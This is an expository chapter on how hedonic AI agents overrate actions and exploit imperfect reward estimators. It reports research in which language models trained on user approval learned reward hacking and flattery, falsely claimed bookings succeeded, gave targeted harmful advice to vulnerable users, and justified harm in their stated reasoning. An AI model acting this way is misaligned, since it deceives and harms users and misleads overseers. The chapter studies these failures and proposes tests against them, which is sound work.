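An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will usually produce less utility than it estimated, even if its hedonic estimator is right on average. Suppose the robot compares ten ways to spend the afternoon, and each would in fact add 2 point-hours to the household's total. Its estimates have a standard error of 1, so most fall between 1 and 3. The highest of the ten estimates will be 3.54 on average, but the household gains only 2 point-hours when the robot chooses that action.

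### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where planners rank options by their estimated value. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and picking the highest favours those that are too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same mechanism to explain why second dates tend to be less exciting than first ones.

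If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the size of the effect depends only on the standard error and the number of options.

| Options compared | How much the agent overrates the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors |
| 100 | 2.51 standard errors |

Cutting the candidates from 100 to 10 removes about 40% of the bias, while halving the standard error removes half of it. The bias also shrinks when the options really differ, because the best-looking one is then more likely to be the best. (Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct their figures for this, but the pattern remained.)

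When every option is equally good, it doesn't matter which one the robot chooses. The harm comes when it compares the winner with an alternative whose value it knows more accurately, such as leaving everybody alone. Suppose each of 100 plans would lower the household's total by 1 point-hour. The best-looking plan will appear to raise it by 1.51 point-hours on average, so the robot will usually carry out that plan when it should have left everybody alone.

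The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which is what the robot would expect of an action before estimating its value in detail:

adjusted estimate = m + (τ² / (τ² + s²)) × (estimate − m)

where

- m is the average true value of actions of this kind;
- τ is the standard deviation of their true values;
- s is the standard error of this estimate.

If all the actions are worth 2, τ is zero and every adjusted estimate is 2, which is correct. If τ and s are both 1, the robot moves each estimate halfway to the average. Before that adjustment, the best-looking of ten actions has an estimate 2.18 above the average and a true value only 1.09 above it, so moving the estimate halfway removes the bias exactly.

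Shrinkage changes the robot's choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. Vacuuming has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. Rearranging the furniture, which the robot has never tried, has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 3. The adjusted estimates are 1.6 and 0.3, so the robot vacuums.

This works well when the agent has records of many similar decisions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that one such method corrected the bias better than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

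A hedonic agent can violate the formula's assumptions in more damaging ways. The formula needs an accurate standard error, but an estimator may report 0.5 in a strange situation where its real error is 5. The formula also assumes that the errors for each action average out to zero. If the estimator scores silence as contentment, it overrates every plan that makes Ana go quiet, and shrinkage reduces this mistake but doesn't remove it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the data while optimisation concentrates on the cases where its error is large and positive.

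### Exploiting the estimator's errors

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evaluator error that training can exploit: omitting a requirement and assessing one wrongly. Leaving Ana off the list of affected individuals is an omission, and scoring her silence as contentment is a wrong assessment. Either error may be rare at first and become common once training rewards it.

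An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimisation corrupts the estimate. Ben complains to a language model about a quarrel with Ana. The model gives a thoughtful reply 49% of the time, a bland one 49% of the time and a flattering one 2% of the time. The true values of these replies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The estimator scores each reply at 0.6 times its true value and wrongly adds 0.4 if the reply is flattering, giving scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

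On the model's original replies, this estimator looks useful because it correctly ranks thoughtful replies above bland ones, and flattering replies are rare. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. λ sets the penalty for departing from the original model, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Price λ | Flattering replies | Average score | Average true value |
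|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the true value rises at first and then falls well below where it began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in experiments with learned reward models. Optimising against an imperfect model eventually lowered performance on a stronger model that stood in for the truth. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n sampling is subject to the optimizer's curse in the same way as the robot's choice among ten plans.

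### Changing the report without the feeling

An agent can also raise people's ratings while their feelings stay the same. The robot could ask Ben how he feels only after dessert. It could mention that most people give an 8, or repeat the question until he gives a high number just to be left alone. The estimator may have been accurate on all earlier ratings, but Ben's ratings no longer reflect his feelings in the same way.

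This problem was at the centre of the dispute over machines that maximise smiles. Unlike an ordinary estimation error, it can't be fixed by collecting more ratings. More ratings from Ana will help if the robot misreads her silence, but they will make the estimator worse if the robot has taught her to give higher ratings. The designer needs a measure that the robot can't influence, such as questions that somebody else asks at times the robot doesn't know.

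### Producing pleasure that the person would refuse

Suppose the language model tells Ben that he was entirely right in the quarrel, and he feels 2 points better for an hour. As a result, he doesn't apologise, and he and Ana each feel 1 point worse for the next ten waking hours. The flattery gains 2 point-hours and loses 20. An agent whose hedonic calculation covers the next day and includes Ana would reject it, so an agent that flatters him here is using a short horizon or leaving people out.

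The harder case involves no such loss. Ben drifts away from friends who argue with him and spends his evenings with an agent that never argues. He is happier for the rest of his life and nobody else is worse off, but he once said that he would hate to end up like that. If the estimates are right, the agent has done what its specification requires.

A hedonist can defend the result. Ben's dread of such a life was unpleasant, and the calculation counted it, but it was also a mistaken forecast. People often refuse things that they go on to enjoy. Respecting his earlier opinion would have made his life worse for the sake of a feeling he no longer has. The hedonist can add that flattery usually ends badly in real life, so we find it hard to imagine a case where it doesn't, and our unease may come from harms that the example rules out.

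The critic answers that Ben wanted friends who told him the truth, not just the feeling of having them. His present contentment can't show that the agent was right to change him, because the agent produced it. The same defence would justify an operation that made him content with anything.

No measurement can settle this, since the two sides can agree about every feeling involved. But a failed estimator could also give a high estimate of happiness while the person objects. Even a committed hedonist therefore has a reason to treat an informed refusal as evidence against the estimate, especially when the estimate covers decades. The critic would respect the refusal even if the estimate were known to be right.

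### Language models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a thumbs-up from users is the reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process with new conversations until the reward stopped rising.

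| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Hearing nothing about an error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the harms |
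| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Feng and colleagues suspected the same false-booking failure in their own booking assistant, where the user is pleased when the score is given and only later finds out that the booking was false.

It's unlikely that every user of a therapy chatbot would approve of encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also tried a mixed population. In the extreme case, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, and their descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and give them harmful replies, while still behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The targeting still emerged when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

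Adding safety data to the training set, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them. The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language, particularly when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

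When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Anyone who supervises a hedonic agent by reading its explanations could therefore miss the harm it does. A log of numerical predictions is more useful, if somebody compares the predictions with what people later report.

The experiment shows that training can find a small group whose feedback rewards harm. The harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model. But the experiment had no real users, and its designers chose settings where they expected trouble, so it can't show how often real feedback rewards harm.

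### The flattering GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

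The update added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the episode is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment about the effect of the ratings alone.

The episode is much better evidence about testing. Automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and launched the update because of the positive results. A flattering model will tend to pass a trial that measures only whether people like it now, because flattery works by being liked. In its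 first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Flattery and loneliness over time

Flattery wasn't confined to that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher in quality, by 9% according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Nobody measured how the other person in each conflict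 felt, which is a serious omission for a hedonic calculation because a friend who never gets an apology may lose more than the user gains.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those given a model talked to it every other day for three weeks about topics such as relationships and careers. People with the flattering model felt better after their conversations than those with the other models, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people, so the difference seems to reflect how that time felt to them. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the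 result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The flattering model could still produce the highest hedonic total. Suppose ten conversations each made somebody feel 1 point better for an hour, and two hours a day with friends then felt 0.1 points worse. With these invented figures, the loss would take 50 days to cancel the gain, more than twice the length of the study. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three models, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Their choice doesn't show whether its total is highest either, because they made it after short conversations, before any later loss could appear.

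A trial by OpenAI and MIT is often cited on whether chatbots make people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition paired text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They had registered their main questions in advance (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse.

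The second finding doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. The first finding is also limited, because everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare chatbot use with none. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, the trial could also have missed an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction.

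*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, over a year. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. Only 439 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. The study also didn't assign anyone to use a companion.

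Together, the trials give good evidence that people like flattery and that it changes their judgement, but there is much less evidence that it lowers total hedonic utility.

### Remedies and their limits

The most common safeguard is to limit departure from a trusted policy by penalising it. In the example of Ben's quarrel, a penalty of 0.1 kept most of the benefit of training, and a penalty of 0.02 ruined it. The designer can't use the score to choose the right penalty, because the score is higher at 0.02. Developers usually average the departure over all conversations, so, like a limit on average harm, this safeguard can miss a policy that changes drastically for only 2% of users. Staying close also preserves the starting model's faults, apparently including a tendency to flatter in most current models.

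Several estimators are better than one if they make different mistakes. Averaging three estimators with independent errors reduces the standard error from 1 to 0.58, so the agent overrates the highest-scoring of 100 actions by 1.45 instead of 2.51. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for language models trained on much the same text, the agent still overrates that action by 2.15. Averaging an unlimited number of such estimators would only reduce this to 1.94.

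A more cautious agent can use the lowest of the estimates, or train against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes. Both methods make it harder for the agent to exploit one estimator's mistake, but they disadvantage people whose feelings are hard to predict. If three estimators predict that a visit will improve an isolated man's mood by 1, 4 and 5 points, an agent that uses the lowest estimate counts only 1, and may visit someone more typical instead.

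Caps limit how much the agent can gain from a single error. With a cap of 3 points per hour, a mistaken estimate of +50 counts as +3. The cap should apply only to pleasure, because a cap on pain would make the agent treat agony as mild discomfort. Caps don't correct errors below the limit, and those can be enough to corrupt the agent's behaviour. A thumbs-up is a capped reward, since nobody can give more than one. Williams and colleagues' model still learned to manipulate people to get it.

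Measuring outcomes after a delay is the most direct way to account for pleasure that leaves people worse off later. If half the reward arrives after the trip, the agent no longer gains by falsely claiming to have made a booking. But delayed ratings are noisy. Suppose people's moods a week later vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the agent's reply changes them by 0.1. Detecting that change reliably takes over 6,000 people in each of two groups, and a training algorithm would need to detect it for many kinds of reply. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, it became unstable. Training on next week's rating also gives the agent an incentive to influence that rating. For now, delayed measures are more useful for testing an agent than for training it.

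*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys such remedies, concludes that none is enough alone, and recommends combining them. Limiting how far the policy changes doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable, and reshaping the reward doesn't withstand aggressive optimisation. Combined remedies still need monitoring, because a policy can learn to exploit the repaired evaluator too, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* observes.

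### Acceptance tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a trained system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. A designer can turn this advice into six tests for a hedonic agent. The designer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. They should also test the finished policy, because training changes the situations the estimator has to judge.

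1. Compare predictions with held-out self-reports. People rate how they feel while the agent is acting and shortly afterwards, and the designer keeps those ratings out of training. Among moments that the estimator scores at +4, the average rating should be close to +4. The clearest sign of trouble is a gap that opens during training, for example if the average prediction rises from 2 to 5 while the average rating stays at 2. This test can't detect a change in how people use the scale, so somebody other than the agent should ask the questions.

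2. Break the errors down by group. The designer subtracts the reported feeling from the predicted one and averages the result separately for the unhappy, the old, the heavy users and so on. An estimator that overrates 2% of people by 5 points and is right about everyone else has an average error of only 0.1. It fails this test if any group's error is large enough to change the agent's decisions about that group. Since the designer may not think of the right groups, someone should also read the conversations that earned the highest rewards in training, where any targeting is most likely to show.

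3. Reword the same outcome. A half-full cup and a half-empty one should get the same score, as should "Ana woke up" and "Ana didn't sleep through". The designer takes a few hundred real decisions, describes each outcome in twenty ways and counts how often the chosen action changes. Frequent changes mean that the agent is responding to phrasing. A planner that writes its own descriptions is especially risky, because it may select the wording along with the plan.

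4. Vary the weights. The designer reruns past decisions with different welfare weights, neutral points and exchange rates between mild and extreme pain, over the whole range that reasonable people would accept. Some decisions will change, as the one about the vacuum does when the dog's weight crosses 0.4. That is acceptable if the agent recognises such cases and asks. It fails if it acts confidently on a choice that depends on one disputed number.

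5. Score the results with a second estimator that the agent has never encountered. It should come from different data and preferably use a different method, such as a model fitted to people's own ratings if the first was a general language model. If the first estimator's score keeps rising during training while the second's levels off or falls, the policy is exploiting the first. RLVER and EIBench, the projects that trained models on simulated moods, are natural candidates for this test. The designer can't keep using the same second estimator to choose between versions, because picking the best of ten versions by its score brings back the optimizer's curse.

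6. Run a randomised trial with delayed measures. One group gets the trained agent, another gets the agent as it was before training, and a third gets none. Researchers record people's feelings at random moments during use and again weeks and months later, and they do the same for the people around them, so that Ana's feelings count when Ben has the agent. Varying the strength of the behaviour helps to identify the cause. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this with how strongly an AI sought a relationship, over 20 daily sessions. The agent fails if moods rise during use and the total over the following months is lower than in the group without it. If many more people drop out of one group than another, the trial hasn't given an answer.

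A trial needs nearly 400 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the drop in social satisfaction. Even then it could miss harm to a small minority, so a failure in the test by group still counts even if the trial's result is good.

The trial is also the best place to check whether the agent improves people's mood in ways they would refuse. Afterwards, researchers can tell participants exactly what the agent did to improve their mood and ask whether they would have agreed to it. If many say no even though the improvement lasted, the agent has passed the test as a hedonic calculator, but its designer has to decide whether that is what they wanted to build.
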